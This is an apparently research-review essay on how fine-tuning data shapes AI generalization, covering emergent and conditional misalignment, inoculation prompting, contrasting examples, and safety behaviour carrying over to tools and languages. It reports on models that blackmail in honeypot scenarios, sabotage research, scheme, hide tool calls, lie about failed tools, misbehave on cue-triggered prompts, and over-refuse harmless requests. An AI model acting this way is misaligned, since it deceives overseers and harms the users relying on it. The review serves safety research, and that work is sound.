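In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on bad responses for each of twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). The bad behaviour carried over easily from one topic to another, but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but its behaviour on other tasks changed less. They found the same pattern in an artificial dataset where they could control how similar the topics and tasks were.

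In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict the spread of misalignment before any fine-tuning. They compared the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts with its average activity on the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness. For the advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gave the model more room to answer badly, but open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

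They then changed only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as short computer programs with the same content. The advice format caused more misalignment than the code format, and switching formats cut the effect by 52.5 percent on average. Format is a surface feature, so surface features can affect how widely a model applies even a broad lesson.

Li and colleagues regard this as evidence against the popular explanation that fine-tuning makes the model adopt an evil persona. When they prompted a model to adopt such a persona, its answers were no worse on prompts closer to the training data. This counts against a complete change of character, but a partial change that is stronger in familiar settings would be harder to rule out.

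Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their badly behaved models on good responses for a single topic and task. In most cases, this reduced the bad behaviour to nearly zero everywhere, even when a different task had caused it. These models had been well behaved before, so restoring good behaviour may be much easier than teaching it for the first time.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples at first seemed to restore a model almost immediately. But when the researchers evened out a superficial property of the training data while keeping its meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. How lasting a recovery looks can therefore depend on surface features of the data.

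### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way, but researchers have had trouble producing such a model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no convincing case of a model that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

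*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several ways to keep a model from generalizing bad behaviour beyond the narrow task it is trained on. One penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and another acts on a direction in its internal activity associated with a bad persona. Both reduced the broad misbehaviour but also made the model learn the narrow task less well. Mixing other data into the training set also reduced the broad misbehaviour, and it was the only approach that left the narrow task intact on all four datasets. In its simplest form, though, it made the model's answers less coherent as more data was added. The added examples probably helped because they showed the model where the bad behaviour should stop.

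A likely reason for the difficulty is that the narrow rule is more complicated. To behave badly only when writing code, a model has to distinguish coding requests from others, whereas the broad rule needs no such condition. This explanation is plausible given the evidence reviewed in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend to learn simple functions first and have difficulty with functions whose output is sensitive to small changes in the input. But the reviewed studies don't measure how complex a rule like "behave badly" is for a particular language model.

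"Simple" can also mean either having small weights or using few features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a small network in which pretraining affects which of the two fine-tuning favours. In the shop regression, neither preference favours honesty over tone. Keeping the weights small gave tone 90 percent of the influence. Minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which favours few features, would give tone all of it, because a weight of 1/3 on tone has the same effect as a weight of 1 on honesty.

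However, a simple rule isn't always shallow, which may explain why models followed surface features in the Deep Value Benchmark but learned something broad from insecure code. In the benchmark, each option more or less states its surface feature, while the model has to infer which value the user cares about. Before it is fine-tuned on insecure code, the model has been trained extensively to give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones, so harmfulness is probably already an easy feature for it to use.

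One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Developers also train models to be honest, yet honesty was among the values models followed least in the benchmark. This may be because the models were predicting someone else's choices. Researchers could test whether a model uses honesty more easily when the decision is its own by fine-tuning it on the shop assistant's confounded requests and then having it respond to casual requests to mislead.

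## What do closely matched contrasting examples add?

Contrasting examples can change what a model learns from the rest of its training data. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples that had little effect alone but a large effect when combined with similar examples that lacked the behaviour. This supports the main part of the second prediction, that contrasts settle an ambiguity that additional confounded examples leave open. But the models learned to depend on a meaningless cue, such as the user's name.

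### Old bird names

Some of the bird names in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) have fallen out of use. Earlier research found that a model trained to answer with these names may start to write as if it lived in the 19th century, even on unrelated subjects. Clarke and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 requests to name a bird. Every request came from a user called Michael, and every answer was one of the old names. They then asked the model ten general questions, such as how many states the US has. When the question came from Michael, 8.1 percent of the answers showed a 19th-century persona.

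A repeat of the training added 20,000 requests from users called James and Alice. The answers to these requests were names that people still use, taken from the same book. After this training, 71.9 percent of the answers to Michael showed the persona, while the rate for the other two users stayed at about 6 percent or less. A second small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 77.3 percent.

The 600 original examples were the same both times. On their own, they fit the rule "use old language when naming birds" as well as the rule "use old language with Michael". The extra examples contradict the first rule, because James and Alice also ask for birds and get current names. In variation theory, this is a contrast in which the request stays the same while the user and the kind of answer change.

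The 71.9 percent figure is probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5 percent had a coherent 19th-century persona, and a stricter second rater accepted an even lower share of a smaller sample. Many of the rejected answers contained only scraps of old-fashioned language. But these scraps also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the effect of the contrast doesn't depend on the judge.

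The contrast also took a lot of data. With up to 1,000 extra examples, the rate stayed below 9 percent, and it began to rise at 3,000, or five for each original example. This experiment doesn't show that replacing a small share of the data would help, which was the second prediction.

### Digits with a white patch

Clarke and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using images. They took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Two rules fit these images: "0 to 4 count as 7" and "anything with the patch counts as 7".

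To find out which rule the network had learned, the researchers tested it on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, a combination it had never seen. It classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. The researchers then added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, which contradict the first rule, and the share classified as 7 rose to 60.5 percent. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

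Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share to 6.2 percent. These images were also correct and had no patch, but they fit both rules. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so neither the amount of data nor the length of training explains the difference.

### How close does the match have to be?

Clarke and colleagues also compared several kinds of extra data in the bird experiment. In the first three rows of the table, 200 of 5,000 training examples had old names. The last row comes from separate runs of various sizes.

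| Extra examples | Persona with Michael, Qwen3-8B | Persona with Michael, Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names of the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Names from the same book still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Modern names of other birds | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| General instructions and answers | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

The closest match worked best. The list of modern names for the same birds included five that belonged to the wrong species. After the researchers corrected them, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 60.1 to 77.5 percent. Each figure is an average of only five or six runs, so some of the rise may be chance.

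General instruction data had no effect here, even though it also came from users called James and Alice. It shows that the model should answer those users normally, but not that it should name birds normally. In another of their experiments, general data had a weak effect, so a contrast doesn't always have to be close to help. Still, the shop's developer shouldn't expect thousands of ordinary helpful chats to replace formal, honest requests from staff.

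### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression much like the shop assistant's. It has one feature for the task, such as naming birds, and one for the cue, such as the name Michael. They calculate how much of the trait the model will attribute to the cue:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is 1 if the model shows the trait in full whenever the cue is present, and 0 if the cue has no effect. The number of examples with both the cue and the trait is n_p, and the number of contrasting examples is n_c. The match between the two kinds of example, q, runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the cue.

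The other two quantities, a and c, come from the regression's penalty on large weights. This penalty has the same effect as adding imaginary examples without the trait, a of them with only the task and c of them with only the cue. A large feature needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, so the penalty barely limits its effect. The task is a much larger feature than a name, so a is much smaller than c.

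The term c/n_p shrinks as examples with the cue accumulate, but the last term matters most. Without contrasts, the last term equals c/a, a large number, so L stays near 0 however many examples have the cue. Each contrast adds q to the denominator and so shrinks the term. The table uses the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 examples that have the cue.

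| Contrasting examples | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The shop assistant is a special case of this formula in which honesty is the cue and tone is the task, with a = 1/9, c = 1 and a very large n_p. Honesty then contributes 0.1 without any contrasts and 0.53 after one, as before. The formula applies equally to values and accidental features, so the same mechanism that could teach the assistant honesty taught Qwen3-8B to treat Michael differently.

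Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and some results don't fit it. In a related experiment on answering in German, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the behaviour without any contrasting examples when it was given enough of the original ones, which the formula rules out. The training algorithm also mattered. With plain gradient descent, Qwen3-8B showed the old persona about equally often whether or not the user was Michael.

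They also compare this to animal conditioning. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model, cues that appear together compete to predict what follows. Suppose a dog always hears a loud bell and sees a dim light before it gets food. The bell acquires most of the association and leaves little for the light. If the bell then sometimes rings alone and no food comes, its association weakens, and the light's association can strengthen when the two again appear together before food. Requests from James and Alice work like the bell ringing alone.

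This explanation doesn't require the learner to notice anything. The experiments therefore support variation theory's advice to use contrasts, but not its account of why they work.

### When the contrast picks out an accident

The effect of a training example depends on the other examples in the set. Clarke and colleagues conclude that testing a batch of data separately does not always show whether it is safe, because its effect may appear only in combination with good data of the same kind. This matters even if nobody intends harm, because bad examples that slip into a large training set will usually have something in common, such as a format or a source, and the good examples around them supply the contrast.

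In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of recipes in which the fish recipes were harmful and all the others were fine. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but they gave some when the researchers changed the questions to mention fish or the sea. When 20 percent of the training recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

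Mixing in good data helps against emergent misalignment, since the models behaved well on most questions. But a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment that remained. Training on good data afterwards had a similar but much smaller weakness. After 10,000 good conversations, a model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format like the one in the code examples.

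Good conduct could depend on an accidental feature of the training data in the same way. If the developer's standard instructions accompanied every careful answer and no careless ones, a model might be careful only when it saw those instructions. None of these experiments tested this directly, but the formula would apply equally.

### Inoculation prompting

One technique deliberately uses a model's tendency to tie behaviour to a cue. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach the model only the capitals, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each question and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered general questions in English, often in capitals. When they trained with an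 instruction to use capitals instead, the model learned Spanish without the capitals.

The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts little pressure on the model to change how it writes in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) also introduced this technique. In one of its tests, a model trained on answers that were both playful and brief learned to be playful but picked up almost none of the brevity. Developers mainly want the technique for behaviour that is hard to remove from the data, such as cheating on tests. Dubiński and colleagues report that developers have already used it in training leading models.

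The meaning of the instruction seems to matter. Tan and colleagues found that instructions describing the unwanted behaviour suppressed it, while a similar instruction that didn't describe it did not. However, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that part of the effect can have a simpler cause. Any fixed text that accompanies every training example can become a cue, so that whatever the model learned is weaker when the text is absent. In some of their seven set-ups, even an irrelevant sentence suppressed what the model was supposed to learn. In the Spanish experiment, irrelevant sentences did not do this, but the inoculating instruction weakened both the Spanish and the capitals.

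Riché and Warncke rephrased the instruction in thousands of ways, so that its exact wording was no longer a reliable cue. Models then usually recovered the wanted trait, but in most set-ups more of the unwanted trait came back too. They used fairly weak models and one run per condition, and couldn't determine how much of inoculation's usual effect comes from the fixed wording.

The unwanted behaviour can also return after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar in form to the original could bring it back, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers instead of another model's, but it didn't disappear. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of the technique that marks the bad examples with an invented word. The model often misbehaved even when the researchers negated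 the instruction containing that word, though this varied widely between runs. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that bring a behaviour back tend to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicts the behaviour's return less well. The finding is a correlation in one family of models.

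Variation theory offers a plausible explanation. If every training example has the same instruction, the model never sees a similar-looking instruction with a different meaning, so the examples don't teach it to respond to the meaning rather than the form.

### Adding the missing contrast

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) supplied this contrast. In one of six set-ups, the researchers wanted a model to learn French from answers that were mostly in French and in capitals. They assumed that a developer could find a few clean examples, here in French without capitals, amounting to 5 percent of the data. They paired these with many different prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and instructions not to use capitals, and repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the instruction to use capitals.

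Averaged over the six set-ups, models trained this way showed much less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than models trained with ordinary inoculation. The improvement also held for kinds of prompt not seen in training. Repetition explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the same clean examples equally often but added the inoculating instruction to those examples too, the models did better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with varied prompts.

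This is close to a direct test of the second prediction, because a small share of the data made a large difference. Repeating a clean 5 percent of the data suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as having 25 or 50 percent distinct clean examples. The unwanted trait appeared more often on average when all the clean examples used a single standard prompt than when their prompts varied. In one set-up, where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, a single prompt worked worse than ordinary inoculation.

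The unwanted trait spread considerably more when examples with it were mixed in among the clean ones used for contrast, but putting clean examples among the rest did little damage. A developer who isn't sure whether an example is clean should therefore leave it out of the contrast.

### Rewriting examples by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) deliberately built contrasting examples. They paid people to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The film, its genre and most of the wording stayed the same, so these shared features no longer predicted the verdict.

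An older kind of neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 percent of new originals correctly, but only 55.7 percent of rewritten ones, little better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7 percent of the originals and 92.0 percent of the rewritten reviews correctly. When trained only on originals, the network had evidently relied on features that happened to accompany praise or criticism. But the rewritten test reviews came from the same editing process as the rewritten training reviews, so the higher scores don't show how the network would do on reviews from elsewhere.

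Later tests on other data were disappointing. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) report that one group found no benefit when models judged whether one sentence follows from another in new kinds of data. A second group found that rewriting examples helped with question answering only if it was much cheaper than writing new ones, and a third found that the two cost about the same.

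Joshi and He traced the failures to what the editors changed. Suppose a picture caption says that two children are eating pizza. An editor can make a statement about it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, a model learns to check verbs and may ignore numbers. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 1,400 examples in which the editors had only inserted words. It scored 79.3 percent on new examples of that kind, better than a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. But it did worse than the ordinary model when the edit changed a quantity (66.3 percent against 74.4 percent) or a negation (55.0 percent against 69.3 percent).

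They also proved that this can happen in a linear model. If editors change only some of the features that matter, the model treats the rest as irrelevant. In the case they analyse, the rewritten data do more harm than good unless the edited features carry at least about 77 percent of the signal, measured by squared size. Editors' habits can also create new surface features. The rewritten sentence pairs strengthened two existing false clues, shared words and negation.

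This weakens the earlier argument for matched contrasts, that the developer only has to change whether a request is honest and needn't know every surface feature. She still has to know the ways a request can be dishonest. Staff might ask the assistant to state something false, leave out a known fault, or say something true but misleading. If all her contrasts replace a false claim with a true one, the assistant might learn to check claims but still conceal faults.

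Joshi and He found that training on more types of edits, with the same total amount of data, improved models' performance on a different set of sentence pairs. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training on reviews rewritten automatically and more freely led to better results on most unfamiliar data than training on people's minimal edits, though not on other reviews that people had rewritten. The smallest change is therefore not always the best contrast. A larger one may alter more of the features that matter, but it is also more likely to alter some that don't.

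### Contrasts chosen with variation theory

*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* uses variation theory to choose the edits. Its tool, Mocha, helps a user teach a model to sort texts into categories. The model learns readable rules from a few examples the user has labelled. A language model then writes counterexamples to these rules, as in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews, and the user labels each one.

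The paper explains the idea using the concept of a sandwich. A user might begin by defining a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat between them. Mocha would respond with something like grilled cheese, which differs only in its filling. If the user accepts it as a sandwich, both the user and the model learn that the filling doesn't have to be meat. The next example might change the number of slices. Mocha shows the unchanged words in grey and the changed ones in black, so the user can see the difference at once.

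In a study with 18 participants, Mocha made labelling more efficient and helped the model learn what the users wanted. Participants also said they understood the model and the data better. These results are encouraging for using the theory to choose examples, but part of the benefit was to the people, for whom the theory was designed.

### Pairs of answers that differ in one respect

Preference training seems well suited to contrast because each example consists of two responses to the same prompt, but those responses usually differ in many ways. If the better response is both more accurate and longer, the pair fits "prefer accurate answers" and "prefer long answers" equally well. The pairs that Google DeepMind produced to teach a trait could have the same problem, because describing the trait to the model doesn't ensure that the two responses differ only in that trait.

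*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method for training reward models on pairs of answers that differ more narrowly. Reward models score responses so that another model can learn from the scores. In Crome, a language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

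Even careful edits have side effects. An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so length and clarity still go together. Crome addresses this by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the reward model learns to score them equally even though one is longer. This teaches it not to reward length alone, without anyone having to identify length as a problem in advance.

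On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2 percent with ordinary training, 82.5 percent with an earlier method for reducing such biases, and 87.8 percent with Crome. On the safety questions, the scores were 77.5, 74.7 and 87.1 percent, in the same order. Scores barely changed on easy chat questions, where ordinary training already reached 97.9 percent.

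Srivastava and colleagues also trained one version on only the edited pairs and several on the edited pairs plus some kind of tied pair. Every version with tied pairs did better than the one without. Tied pairs are a form of the generalization pattern, so this result, like the regression, supports using both patterns. It doesn't show which pattern contributes more, because no version was trained on tied pairs alone.

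### Refusing the right requests

Refusals of harmless requests are a familiar result of a confounded feature. If most training prompts that contain the word "kill" are dangerous, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. A matched pair would contain this question, followed by a helpful answer, and a similarly worded request for help with violence, followed by a refusal. The formal, honest request in the shop has the same purpose.

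Crome provides some indirect evidence that contrasts help here. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write several answers to each request and used a reward model to pick the best. The answers picked by Crome's reward model complied with harmful requests less often than those picked by the other two reward models, and refused harmless requests about as often. A reward model that was simply more cautious would have picked more refusals for both kinds of request. Srivastava and colleagues credit the contrasting pairs with drawing a more accurate boundary around harmful content. But these pairs varied the answers and kept the request the same, so we can infer little from this result about how well a model would learn from matched requests.

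## Does varying the circumstances make safe behaviour hold in new settings?

Varying the circumstances often helps, but it is hard to predict how far the benefit will extend. The third prediction was that a value carries over along the dimensions that training varied, and less reliably along those it held constant. As predicted, models that refuse requests in chat often fail to refuse them when given tools. But refusals carry over better to new languages, and a model trained to ignore one misleading cue can become less sensitive to others.

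### The gap in Claude 4's training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail: harmlessness training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have generalized badly, or harmlessness training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now favour the third explanation, partly because models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. But that reinforcement learning used only harmlessness environments, so the improvement is weak evidence against the second explanation.

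Another result fits the idea of a gap better. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the name is only a surface feature.

The researchers then tested whether more varied training would help. They ran reinforcement learning on several mixes of environments, starting from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 after some initial fine-tuning. The ordinary environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation). The new environments used the same user requests but added tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a person.

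Kutasov and colleagues measured progress with honeypot evaluations, fictional scenarios where the model could gain something by acting unethically, for instance through blackmail. Scores improved faster when the training mix included the new environments. They call this effect substantial in their introduction and small but significant in their results. The second description seems safer.

The experiment added tools and new system prompts together, which makes its apparent support for the third prediction uncertain. Some of the prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The presence of a tool should not affect whether the model refuses, but a stated justification bears directly on what the model is supposed to judge. Honeypot scenarios also tend to give the model a reason to misbehave, such as a strong goal. The improvement may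 therefore have come from practice at resisting such reasons, and the tools may have contributed nothing. Adding the tools and the system prompts separately would have shown which mattered.

There is already evidence against a strict version of the prediction, in which behaviour never carries over to a dimension that training held constant. In the same paper, training on chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas greatly reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot scenarios, even though Claude used no tools in those chats.

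### More kinds of unsafe behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that diverse data is important for generalization. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a similar idea on guard models, which read a conversation and flag it if the assistant's behaviour looks unsafe. They got more mixed results.

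Researchers trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. They then measured what share of each kind a guard model caught with its threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations.

Next, they compared two ways of adding the other six kinds to the training data. First, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus a different one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the models flagged it. Then they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six kinds. Both approaches can benefit if one of the added kinds resembles the kind being tested, but only the second can benefit from learning about several kinds together. If variety itself helps, the single guard model should do better.

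The table shows the results for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. In the scheming conversations, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan.

| Kind of failure tested | Original data only | Any of six guard models | One guard model, all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
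| Hiding tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other base models. The single guard model caught more scheming every time, by 5 to 34 percentage points. But it always caught fewer attempts to control the user, and it caught fewer jailbreaks in five of the six cases. They conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone.

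The comparison somewhat favours the six separate guard models, because each could flag 1 percent of safe conversations, or up to 6 percent together. This may account for some of their extra catches. Training on all six other kinds of data usually worked better than training on the original data alone, but the share of controlling behaviour caught fell from 72.0 to 68.6 percent with one base model and from 84.7 to 81.5 percent with another.

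Insecure code is the clearest example of a kind that variety did not cover. None of the other kinds involves writing code, and no guard model trained on them caught more than about 10 percent of the insecure code. Training on one kind did help models catch similar kinds, as the third prediction suggests. When the Gemma 2 9B guard model was trained on hidden tool calls, the share of lies about tools it caught rose from 0.6 to 28.4 percent. But training on jailbreaks also raised the share of hidden tool calls it caught, from 2.8 to 20.8 percent, and it isn't obvious what jailbreaks and hidden tool calls have in common.

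A guard model only judges behaviour, so these results may not apply to how a model behaves. But they show that adding more kinds of examples can affect some new cases very differently from others.

### How much variety is enough?

Varied training has a longer history in robotics. A method called domain randomization became popular in the late 2010s. Researchers trained a robot's software in a simulator and randomly changed features such as lighting, textures and friction, hoping the real world would then look like one more variation. This protects the robot against differences within the range the simulator covered, much as in the third prediction.

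In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) measured how much variety a language model needs in training before it can follow new instructions. They trained small models to apply rules such as "replace 'iss' with 'art'", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Each training set had a million examples but a different number of distinct rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 did, even with few examples of each.

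The kind of rules mattered as well as their number. When every training rule involved strings with a special structure, such as each character repeated many times, models failed on rules with less repetition. Mixing several such structures helped, provided there were enough rules. Similarly, with the number of algebra examples fixed at 50,000, a larger, pretrained model became better at applying new rules as its training data covered more rules.

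These thresholds come from an artificial task, so a developer can't use them to work out how many situations a model must be trained on to learn honesty. But if learning a value also involves a threshold, a developer could add variety for some time without seeing any benefit and might wrongly conclude that variety doesn't help.

### From chat to tools

Like Claude 4, some other models behave well in chat but badly with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They tested each harmful request both in plain chat and with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by requesting protected data. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

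The share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call depended considerably on what the system prompt emphasized (last three columns of the table).

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
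| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The presence of tools may not be the only cause, because the requests in the tool versions also named the tools to use and so were worded differently from those in the chat versions. Command R's figures are also low partly because it rarely called any tool.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026), an earlier study of six models, found that a model could refuse a request in writing while carrying out the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety.

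To look for an explanation, Gupta and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. But the weaker activity is only part of the explanation, because restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and in most models a minority. When this prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no tool call at all instead of a safer one.

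Both studies tested finished models whose full training data is unknown, so they cannot show that a lack of tools in safety training caused the failures. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, came closer to testing the cause by fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then checking whether the models would still fetch a web page to help with such requests. In three cases, this text-only training reduced harmful calls while the models still used the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, and each result comes from a single training run.

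Experience with tools is not enough to make a model safe either. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), agents that operate a computer avoided 6.7 percent of attacks when trained only to complete tasks. Adding examples of how to handle risks, but no refusals, raised this to 13 percent. According to the paper, agents learned when to stop mainly from examples of refusal. These agents had the opposite problem to the regression that was trained only on refusals and refused everything.

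### Across languages

Refusals seem to carry over more easily from one language to another, at least in some models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested models after safety training in only high-resource languages, those with plenty of text available. In a multilingual test, attacks succeeded 1.16 percent of the time against Gemma-2-9B and 5.88 percent against Qwen3-8B, so the same training data can leave one model more vulnerable to attack than another. In another test, attacks against Qwen3-8B succeeded 23.39 percent of the time. Adding other languages to the training made the transfer more stable.

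*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examined the internal direction associated with refusing. The direction found with English or Belarusian prompts also influenced refusals in other languages, but the one found with Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little or no effect in any other language. The model's safety training had not worked well in Bashkir and Tajik. Transfer seems to depend on the behaviour being reliable in the source language.

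Safe behaviour may carry over more easily to new languages than to tool use because of what pretraining text contains. It expresses the same ideas in many languages, so a model may already represent a harmful request similarly in all of them. It probably contains far fewer records of an assistant deciding whether to call a tool. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the regression that started with some weight on the value.

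Covering a new language may not take many examples. Feng and colleagues combined a guard model with a detector for conversations unlike the training data. The combined system flagged 98.4 percent of safe conversations they had translated into Swahili, but only 7.6 percent after they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's data. The detector only had to learn that Swahili is not unusual, which is much easier than learning a value.

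### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. It is a form of the generalization pattern.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a remark from the user suggesting an answer, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They picked the suggested answers at random so that some were correct. If every suggestion had been wrong, the model could have learned to reject suggestions instead of ignoring them.

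They tested the model on new kinds of question, with this cue and eight others. The table shows how much each cue swayed the model. For most cues, the figure is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it is how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained further on its own answers to questions without cues.

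| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares next to the right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| A flawed argument for one answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
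| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The benefit extended to cues very different from the one varied in training. A user's suggestion and a black square have little in common except that each is something in the prompt that points to an answer. The training had no effect when the order of the answers changed, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because reordering adds nothing to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore.

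Varying the training cue itself also helped. The researchers had written the user's suggestion in 64 slightly different ways, added a negated version and changed its position in the prompt. When they used only one version, the average effect of the eight other cues fell by 20 percent instead of 37 percent, not much more than the 12 percent in the control. This is some of the best evidence that varying a surface feature helps a model generalize. It also suggests that the third prediction is too narrow, because varying one cue reduced the influence of several others.

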